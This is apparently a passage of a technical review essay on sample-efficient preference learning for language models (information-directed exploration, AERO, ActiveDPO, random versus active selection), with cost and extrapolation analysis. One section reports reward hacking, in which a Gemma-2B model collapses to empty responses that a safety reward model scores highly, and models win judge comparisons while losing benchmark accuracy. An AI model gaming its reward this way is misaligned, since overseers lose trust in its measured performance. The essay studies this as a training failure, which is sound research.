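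Several of the same researchers removed that limit in a larger experiment. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on up to 200,000 labels, each for a different prompt. The prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, summarisation and other common uses. The researchers compared four methods, all of which used a reward model and collected labels in batches of 64.

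- **Offline training** collected every label on responses from the starting model, fitted a reward model and then trained the language model against it.
- **Periodic training** did the same, but after every 25,600 labels it used the newest language model to write the next responses. It then trained a new reward model and language model from the beginning on all the labels so far.
- **Online training** updated both models after every 64 labels.
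- **Information-directed exploration** was online training with a better choice of responses to compare.

In the last method, the language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts each response's chance of winning, and the method sends the labeller the pair whose predictions vary most across the networks. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero and a label would add little information. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, a label shows which half is closer to the truth. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

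Online training had a tendency to collapse after a certain number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge. Their update raises the probability of response $Y$ in proportion to

$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Each pair appears in both orders. If $p$ is 0.7 and $\epsilon$ is zero, the better response gets a signal of +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, an invented value, the signals are +0.25 and −0.15, so the update encourages more than it discourages. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

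Periodic and online training both beat offline training, and information-directed exploration did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work achieved gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. The best online method they tried without a reward model improved somewhat on offline training but fell well short of their own online method. This fits the evidence that a reward model can reduce the number of labels needed.

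### What else differed between the methods

The methods differed in how much training they did per label as well as in which responses they compared. These counts assume that offline training also used 64 prompts per language model update.

| | Offline | Online and information-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model updates per 64 labels | 1 | 2 |
| Responses written per label | 4 | 32 |
| Ordered pairs used to train the language model, per label | 2 | 8 |

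Online training makes its second update on 64 extra prompts, with all the feedback coming from the reward model. At equal label counts, the online methods have therefore made twice as many updates and used four times as many pairs, which could explain part of their lead.

When the methods are compared at equal win rates instead, information-directed exploration used fewer labels, updates and responses than offline training. It used 20,000 labels, about 625 updates and about 640,000 responses, while offline training used 200,000 labels, up to 3,125 updates and about 800,000 responses.

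The comparison between online training and information-directed exploration is the least confounded, because the two differ mainly in how they choose the pair to label. Information-directed exploration also has a more complex final stage in its reward model, but Asghari and colleagues found that this did not help the other methods. The comparison between offline and online training is harder to interpret, because online training not only uses fresher responses but also adds the nudge, the extra updates and training on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses.

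For offline training only, Asghari and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 160 updates and kept the one with the highest win rate. This gave offline training an advantage, because overtraining could not lower its curve. They chose the checkpoint on 1,000 prompts and measured the reported win rate on another 1,000, which avoids an upward bias. With 200,000 labels, comparing about 20 checkpoints took about 20,000 judgements that the horizontal axis leaves out, as many as information-directed exploration used for training. Counting the checkpoint judgements would make offline training look slightly worse, though tuning all four methods on the same prompts also used judgements that no curve includes.

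### One simulator for labels and evaluation

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, rather than people, did the labelling and evaluation. For labelling, it scored both responses in each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula turned the two scores into a probability, and a random draw with that probability decided the label. The same reward model then judged the trained models against the starting model. Asghari and colleagues removed two sources of noise from this comparison by averaging the probabilities instead of drawing winners, and by having the trained and starting models always choose the most probable next token.

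The same simulator provides the preference labels and judges the responses, so the experiment shows how quickly each method learns the simulator's preferences, but not whether people would see the same improvement. Rescoring the saved responses with a separate judge would have been an easy check.

The simulator also suits the method unusually well because its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learned reward models assume. Real annotators disagree with one another and get tired, so selecting the most disputed pairs might send them more of the comparisons they answer least consistently. Asghari and colleagues defend their design by arguing that Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models being trained, so its choices are too complex for those models to imitate easily, as human choices may be.

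Neither the paper's text nor its captions mention repeated runs or error bars. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.6 points. Suppose offline training gains 5 points each time its labels increase tenfold. An error of 1 point then changes the estimated number of labels by a factor of $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6, so a measured tenfold reduction in labels could really be about sixfold or sixteenfold. Evaluation noise of this size cannot account for the whole reduction. Variation between training runs could be larger, but the paper gives no way to estimate it.

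### Linear and logarithmic label axes

Asghari and colleagues plot labels on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. They argue that a linear axis hides important differences between methods. The first 20,000 labels take up only a tenth of a linear axis that runs to 200,000. That tenth includes the whole stretch in which information-directed exploration overtakes offline training's final result.

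A logarithmic axis also makes relative sample efficiency visible. The horizontal distance between two curves at a given win rate is

$$\log n_B(w) - \log n_A(w) = \log \frac{n_B(w)}{n_A(w)},$$

so a tenfold saving has the same width anywhere on the plot. If one method always needs a tenth of the labels, its curve is the other's shifted to the left. If the gap widens towards the top, the saving grows with the target.

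The disadvantage of a logarithmic axis is that distance along it isn't proportional to labeling cost. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 labels looks as wide as the step from 100,000 to 200,000, which costs a hundred times as much. When a curve rises in a straight line on this axis, each additional label adds less to the win rate than the one before. If every doubling adds 3 points, the first 3 points after 1,000 labels take 1,000 more labels, but the same gain after 64,000 takes 64,000 more.

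The choice of axis also affects the area under a curve. A linear axis gives half the weight to the second half of the labels, while a logarithmic axis from 1,000 to 100,000 labels gives half the weight to the first 10,000. A method that improves quickly at first can therefore have a larger area than another method on the logarithmic axis but a smaller area on the linear one.

### Where the 1,000-fold figure comes from

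The most striking number in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* is a projection. Asghari and colleagues estimate that their method with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion. They fitted a curve of the following form to each method:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the share of lost comparisons, $1 - w$, falls as labels are added. Each doubling of the labels multiplies this share by $2^{-b}$.

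Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ describe exploration and $a_2$ and $b_2$ offline training. The two win rates are equal when $(n_1/a_1)^{b_1} = (n_2/a_2)^{b_2}$. Solving for the number of offline labels and dividing by $n_1$ gives the projected gain:

$$\frac{n_2}{n_1} = \frac{a_2}{n_1}\left(\frac{n_1}{a_1}\right)^{b_1/b_2}.$$

The gain is therefore proportional to $n_1$ raised to the power $b_1/b_2 - 1$. If the two methods had the same $b$, the gain would stay at tenfold however many labels they used. Asghari and colleagues do not state the fitted values, but the ratio follows from their headline figures. When the number of exploration labels rises from 20,000 to 1 million, a factor of 50, the matching offline count rises from 200,000 to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000, so the gain grows from tenfold to 1,000-fold. Since $50^{2.18} \approx 5{,}000$, $b_1$ must be about 2.2 times $b_2$.

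The offline data end at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve 5,000-fold. The data cover at most a 3,125-fold range, if the fit starts at the first batch of 64 labels. The exploration curve needs a much shorter extension, at least fivefold.

The table uses an invented example to show how sensitive such a projection is. Offline training reaches 60% with 20,000 labels and 65% with 200,000, while exploration reaches 65% with 20,000 and 74% with 200,000. The measured saving at 65% is therefore tenfold, since exploration needs one-tenth as many labels. The first row comes from fitting the formula through these points, and each other row changes one assumption.

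| Assumption | Offline labels needed to match 1 million exploration labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.2 billion | 1,200 |
| Offline win rate with 20,000 labels is 59% | 310 million | 310 |
| Offline win rate with 20,000 labels is 61% | 9.3 billion | 9,300 |
| Both curves approach 90% instead of 100% | 2.9 billion | 2,900 |
| Exploration reaches only 75% with 1 million labels | 66 million | 66 |

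Changing one early measurement by one point changes the projected gain by a factor of four to eight, while the measured saving at 65% remains tenfold. A fit to many checkpoints would be more stable than this fit to two, though the checkpoints' errors would be correlated.

The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. This is unlikely because a trained model can at best tie when the starting model already gives the best possible answer, such as the correct letter in a multiple-choice question. Ties on a fifth of the prompts would produce the 90% limit in the table. Offline training might also level off much earlier, because its labels describe only the starting model's responses. Asghari and colleagues cite evidence that current methods gain little from much larger preference datasets. If offline training never reached the target, the gain would have no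 finite value, so a figure of 1,000 would be wrong.

The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, also treats the improvement within the simulator as the solid result and the 1,000-fold figure as an extrapolation that may not hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger starting models.

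## Experiments that also count computing time

Methods that need few labels often generate many extra responses and score them with extra models. A plot of win rate against labels doesn't include this computing, so some researchers also report GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors in use multiplied by the hours they run. Singhal and colleagues plot the same AERO runs against training rounds, labels and GPU-hours, which shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the measure on the horizontal axis. In other experiments, the extra computing had no consistent benefit.

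### How AERO chooses what to label

Like SEA, AERO uses 20 small reward models. For each prompt in a batch, every reward model votes for its favourite among the language model's 20 responses. If a share $p_j$ of the votes goes to response $j$, the disagreement on prompt $x$ is the entropy of the votes:

$$VE(x) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

This is zero if all 20 reward models choose the same response, 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and 3.0 if each chooses a different one.

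AERO then divides the batch at the level of disagreement that best separates a high group from a low group. The outside labeller compares two responses to each prompt in the high group. For the low group, the reward models pick the pair they are most confident about and label it themselves. The dividing point changes with each batch, so nobody has to fix in advance what share of prompts gets an outside label.

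The language model trains on labels from both the reward models and the outside labeller, but the reward models learn only from the outside labels, so they don't reinforce their own mistakes. When Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the reward models' labels, 76.4% matched the outside labeller's choice. AERO therefore needs fewer outside labels, but some of the labels it trains on are noisy.

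### The same runs on three axes

The main experiment trains Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds, with three seeds per method. A reward model with 8 billion parameters labels the preferences and judges every checkpoint against the starting model. Besides online DPO and SEA, the comparison includes COPO, which modifies the DPO loss by adding a bonus for unfamiliar responses. The table gives the average resources used per run.

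| | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside labels | 64,000 | 64,000 | 45,300 | 27,300 |
| Responses generated | 128,000 | 192,000 | 1,280,000 | 1,280,000 |
| GPU-hours | 22 | 33 | 57 | 53 |
| Hours on two GPUs | 11 | 17 | 28 | 27 |

AERO used fewer than half as many labels as online DPO but generated ten times as many responses and took about 2.4 times as long.

When plotted against labels, AERO's average curve is the highest for most of training. It leads SEA by a small margin and online DPO and COPO by a larger one. When plotted against rounds, AERO matches or beats the other methods for much of training.

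Measured by GPU-hours, online DPO leads at first because AERO completes far fewer rounds in the same time. AERO overtakes it at about 12 GPU-hours per run and stays ahead. SEA takes about as long per round as AERO, so the comparison between AERO and SEA changes little when measured by GPU-hours instead of rounds.

Where the curves cross, the two methods have the same win rate and have used the same computing time, so comparing their label counts directly measures sample efficiency. If GPU time accumulates evenly over a run, AERO has used roughly 6,000 labels by that point (about round 112), and online DPO has used roughly 34,000 (about round 269). AERO therefore needed less than a fifth as many labels to reach that win rate, which was probably between 57% and 60%.

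Every run follows a cosine learning-rate schedule over all 500 rounds, which affects the label and GPU-hours comparisons in opposite ways. AERO completes this schedule after 27,300 labels, but online DPO reaches that number at round 213, when its learning rate is still about 61% of its peak. A shorter online DPO run whose schedule ended at 27,300 labels might have come closer to AERO on the label axis. At the GPU-hours crossing, online DPO is further through its schedule, with its learning rate at 44% of the peak against 88% for AERO, so the schedule is unlikely to explain AERO's lead on that axis.

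### How much the choice of prompts contributes

AERO differs from online DPO in several ways, so its lead could have causes other than choosing prompts by disagreement. Singhal and colleagues therefore compared AERO with a version that sends the same share of prompts to the labeller but picks them at random. AERO had a larger area under its win-rate curve with all three seeds. This suggests that choosing by disagreement helps, but three seeds provide only weak evidence.

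They also fixed the share of prompts sent to the labeller, always choosing those with the most disagreement. The results after 500 rounds were:

| Share sent to the labeller | Outside labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| AERO, about 46% on average | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

The fixed shares were run once each, while AERO's ranges cover three runs. Increasing the number of outside labels from 10,400 to 39,800 made almost no difference to the win rate. AERO's automatic threshold therefore seems to lead to many more outside labels than necessary, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute most of AERO's gains to choosing prompts by disagreement. But if outside labels matter so little in this range, much of the saving may come from using reward models to label the remaining prompts.

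*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) offers separate evidence for choosing pairs by uncertainty. Its method scores most pairs with a reward model that needs little computation and sends the uncertain ones to a language-model judge that needs much more. On tests of reward-model accuracy, sending the uncertain pairs to the judge did significantly better than sending the same number of pairs at random.

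### The same checkpoints under other judges

AERO's main curves measure how well it learned the labeller's preferences. Singhal and colleagues also tested the checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The table gives final length-controlled win rates, with standard errors for results averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% | 11.1% ± 0.5 | 11.5% ± 0.5 | 11.7% ± 0.4 |
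| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% | 12.5% ± 0.4 | 14.2% ± 0.2 | 15.3% ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% | 38.9% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

On the 1B model, the results for AERO, SEA and COPO overlap, and Singhal and colleagues do not claim a winner. AERO leads SEA on Qwen by 1.1 points, but an unpaired 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.3. The 8B results come from one run per method. A tie with SEA still favours AERO, because it used about 40% fewer labels on the 1B model and a third fewer on the 8B model.

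The two judges broadly agreed on the order of the methods. Singhal and colleagues compared the judges' rankings early, midway and at the end of training for each of the three models, and all nine rank correlations were positive. But each ranking has only four methods, so a random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.4, the lowest value they found, 37.5% of the time. Two of the nine correlations were that low, including the one for the 1B model at the end of training, where the main curves show AERO ahead.

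The final 8B checkpoints scored similarly on Arena-Hard, the benchmark of difficult requests. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a correction for length and formatting, online DPO scored 17.7%, AERO 17.2%, the starting model 17.0%, SEA 15.8% and COPO 15.1%. The 95% intervals extend 1.2 to 1.8 points in each direction. AERO raised the same model's AlpacaEval score from 29.7% to 44.4%, so the size of its improvement depends heavily on the test.

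### When random selection is hard to beat

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026), Oh and colleagues tested whether active selection helps online DPO more than random selection when the number of training pairs stays the same. Their active selection rule resembles the combined rule in the original active-learning experiments, which selects by entropy and then by certainty.

They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks: avoiding harmful answers, being helpful and following general instructions. Each run made 625 updates, with 64 pairs per update. Training used every pair four times, which implies about 10,000 labels per run. The labellers were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5, and each also judged the models trained on its labels. Every result is an average over three seeds.

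Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and labeller. The table shows how varied the results were, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Labeller and judge | Model and task | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B, general | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 |
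| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B, general | 45.9% ± 25.8 | 53.4% ± 1.9 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B, harmlessness | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 |

With GPT-5 models as labellers, random selection won all six comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. Active selection's largest leads came with very large variation between runs, so three seeds are too few to tell whether those leads are real.

One cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the model also took 20.2 times as long with active selection as with random selection (181 seconds versus 9 on an H200 GPU). The extra time matters most when labels are cheap. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the additional 172 seconds cost about 10 cents, so saving one $1 human label per cycle would more than cover it, but active selection did not consistently save labels in the experiments.

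### Win rates that rise as models get worse

Oh et al. also tested each trained model on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They report that when a weak reward model built on DeBERTa served as both labeller and judge, the trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons with the starting model while losing over 10 points of benchmark accuracy. One of these models answered a question about what naphthalene does with an unrelated statement that an election had not been rigged.

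The averages are less clear-cut than that description. The two combinations that lost more than 10 points on average under DeBERTa both used random selection on the harmlessness task. Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 points, and its win rate averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Those numbers imply two runs above 90% and one near 29%, but the averages don't show which run lost the most accuracy. The evidence from Qwen3-1.7B is steadier. Its win rate averaged 97.9% and its loss averaged 5.3 points, and both varied little between seeds.

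One run with Gemma-2B shows how severe the failure can be. Beaver, a reward model for safety, was both the labeller and the judge. The table tracks the model's responses to 16 prompts.

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

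The model ended up writing empty responses, yet its win rate was higher than at the start. Empty responses contain nothing harmful, which may be why a safety model scored them higher. Checking the average response length or reading a few responses would have revealed the problem immediately.

Active selection did avoid collapses in some of these settings. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy with random selection under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa. With active selection, it gained 0.1 points under Beaver and lost 0.4 under DeBERTa. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make fragile training more stable.

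On the general-instruction task, however, models also collapsed with active selection. With DeBERTa as the labeller, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. With Skywork as the labeller, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with either method. The standard deviation of the benchmark change was above 10 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. The difference is in the direction Oh and colleagues suggest, but there are too few collapses to establish that active selection prevents them.

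### Why ActiveDPO found an advantage

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, reached a more favourable conclusion about active selection with a different rule. For each pair, their method calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to raise the implied reward of one response relative to the other. This gives a vector $v$, the difference between two gradients. The method then selects the pair with the highest score

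$$\sqrt{v^\top V^{-1} v},$$

where the matrix $V$ records the directions of the pairs already selected. Suppose $V$ starts at 1 in each of two directions and nine selected pairs have all pointed in the first. Another pair in that direction scores $\sqrt{1/10}$, or about 0.32, and a pair in the other direction scores 1. The rule therefore favours pairs that would change the model in new ways.

In each round, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 possible pairs, and the method selected 50 for labelling. Reward models built on DeBERTa supplied the labels and then scored the trained model's responses to 100 prompts. With Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, ActiveDPO consistently had a higher average reward than random selection and two other active methods on summaries and long answers to questions. In a separate comparison by win rate, it generally led only in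 the last few rounds.

The difference in selection rules probably explains part of the disagreement with Oh and colleagues. Lin and colleagues also tested a rule based on the difference in implied reward, which did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. They argue that such a rule helps early on, when it selects pairs that the model confidently misranks. Once the model ranks most pairs correctly, a large difference usually means the model is confident and right, so the label adds little information. The two papers agree on this point more than their conclusions suggest.

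The experiments also differed in how much selection could help. Lin and colleagues labelled one candidate pair in 60. Oh and colleagues used about 10,000 labels with a pool of 10,000 prompts, so their selection rule may have had much less opportunity to skip uninformative ones.

Oh and colleagues suggest another explanation, that modern models already contain so much knowledge that almost any sample of their responses is informative enough. Lin and colleagues also note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. But active selection had an advantage with Gemma-2B in one paper and no consistent advantage with it in the other, so the age and size of the models cannot fully explain the difference.

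The choice of judge weakens the evidence for ActiveDPO. Lin and colleagues judged long answers with the same DeBERTa reward model that gave damaged models high win rates in Oh and colleagues' experiments, so a higher average reward from it doesn't show that the responses are better. An independent judge and a few capability benchmarks would make the result much more convincing.

Successful methods such as AERO and Asghari and colleagues' method use an ensemble of reward models to measure uncertainty, and also train the language model on the reward models' judgements. Oh and colleagues held the number of training pairs constant and added no such judgements. Their result is therefore weak evidence about methods that combine selection with a learned reward model.

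### Putting a price on labels and computing

Lin and colleagues justify their method's extra computing by arguing that human labels usually cost far more. Whether that holds in a particular case depends on prices. If a run uses $L$ labels at price $p$ each and $H$ GPU-hours at price $g$ each, its total cost is

$$\text{Cost} = L\,p + H\,g.$$

The calculation below applies this formula to Singhal and colleagues' runs on the 1B model, using assumed prices. The assumed computing price is $2 per GPU-hour for the A100s they used. Holori's *AWS p4d.24xlarge Price* lists a cloud machine with eight A100s at $21.96 an hour in July 2026, or $2.74 per GPU. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 in November 2026 for a group of GPUs that includes the A100.

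The calculation uses representative prices of $1 for a label from a person and $0.001 for one from a cheap model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human preference label costs about $1.30, and calculate that a 32-billion-parameter model could judge 105,882 pairs 32 times each for $1,053, or about $0.0003 per judgement. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a short TikTok comment for hate speech cost $0.083 with people and $0.001 with GPT-5.2.

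| Method | Labels | GPU-hours | Total at $1 per label | Total at $0.001 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 64,000 | 22.3 | $64,045 | $109 |
| COPO | 64,000 | 33.3 | $64,067 | $131 |
| SEA | 45,300 | 56.7 | $45,413 | $159 |
| AERO | 27,300 | 53.3 | $27,407 | $134 |

At $1 per label, computing hardly affects the total, and AERO costs less than half as much as online DPO. At $0.001, online DPO is the cheapest method. AERO uses 36,700 fewer labels than online DPO and 31 more GPU-hours, which cost $62. The two totals are therefore equal when a label costs

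$$\frac{\$62}{36{,}700} \approx \$0.0017.$$

The break-even price rises in proportion to the price of computing, so at $2.74 per GPU-hour it would be about $0.0023. Even the TikTok study's price for human labels, $0.083, is far above either break-even price.

These totals cover complete runs, which end at different win rates. AERO ends with a higher win rate than online DPO, so part of its extra computing time produces a better model by the labeller's standard. It would be fairer to compare the computing time each method needs to reach the same win rate.

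The GPU-hours curves give a partial answer. Online DPO finishes after 22.3 GPU-hours. After the same computing time, AERO is at about round 209, has used roughly 12,000 labels, and already has a higher win rate. AERO therefore needs at most $45 of computing and 12,000 labels to match online DPO's final win rate. At $1 per label, the total is about $12,045 for AERO and $64,045 for online DPO. At $0.001 per label, the totals are $57 and $109. Online DPO no longer has a cost advantage when labels are cheap, because that advantage came from running AERO for longer than necessary.

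Online DPO still reaches lower target win rates with less computing, up to the point where the curves cross at 12 GPU-hours, so very cheap labels would favour it for those targets. These conclusions rest on three seeds and on a judge that also supplied the labels. The Arena-Hard results suggest that the same difference in quality might not appear with another judge.

The running times also apply only if the labeller responds almost immediately, because an online method has to wait for labels in every round. If people needed ten minutes to label each batch, 500 rounds would add more than 80 hours, far more than the 16-hour difference between AERO and online DPO. AERO might have a shorter wait because it needs fewer outside labels per round, but it would still need some in all 500 rounds.

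Banerjee and colleagues plotted results against money spent. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or synthetic preference pairs, with two seeds per setting. On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within a few hundred dollars. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never caught up with synthetic data.

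Their dollar axis includes the cost of producing the data but not the cost of training on it. For $1,000, a developer could get 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones, and two passes over the synthetic pairs take more than 120 times as many updates as two passes over the human-labelled ones. Two points at the same annotation cost can therefore differ greatly in computing time. The study's experiments took about 9,650 GPU-hours in total, which the axis also leaves out.
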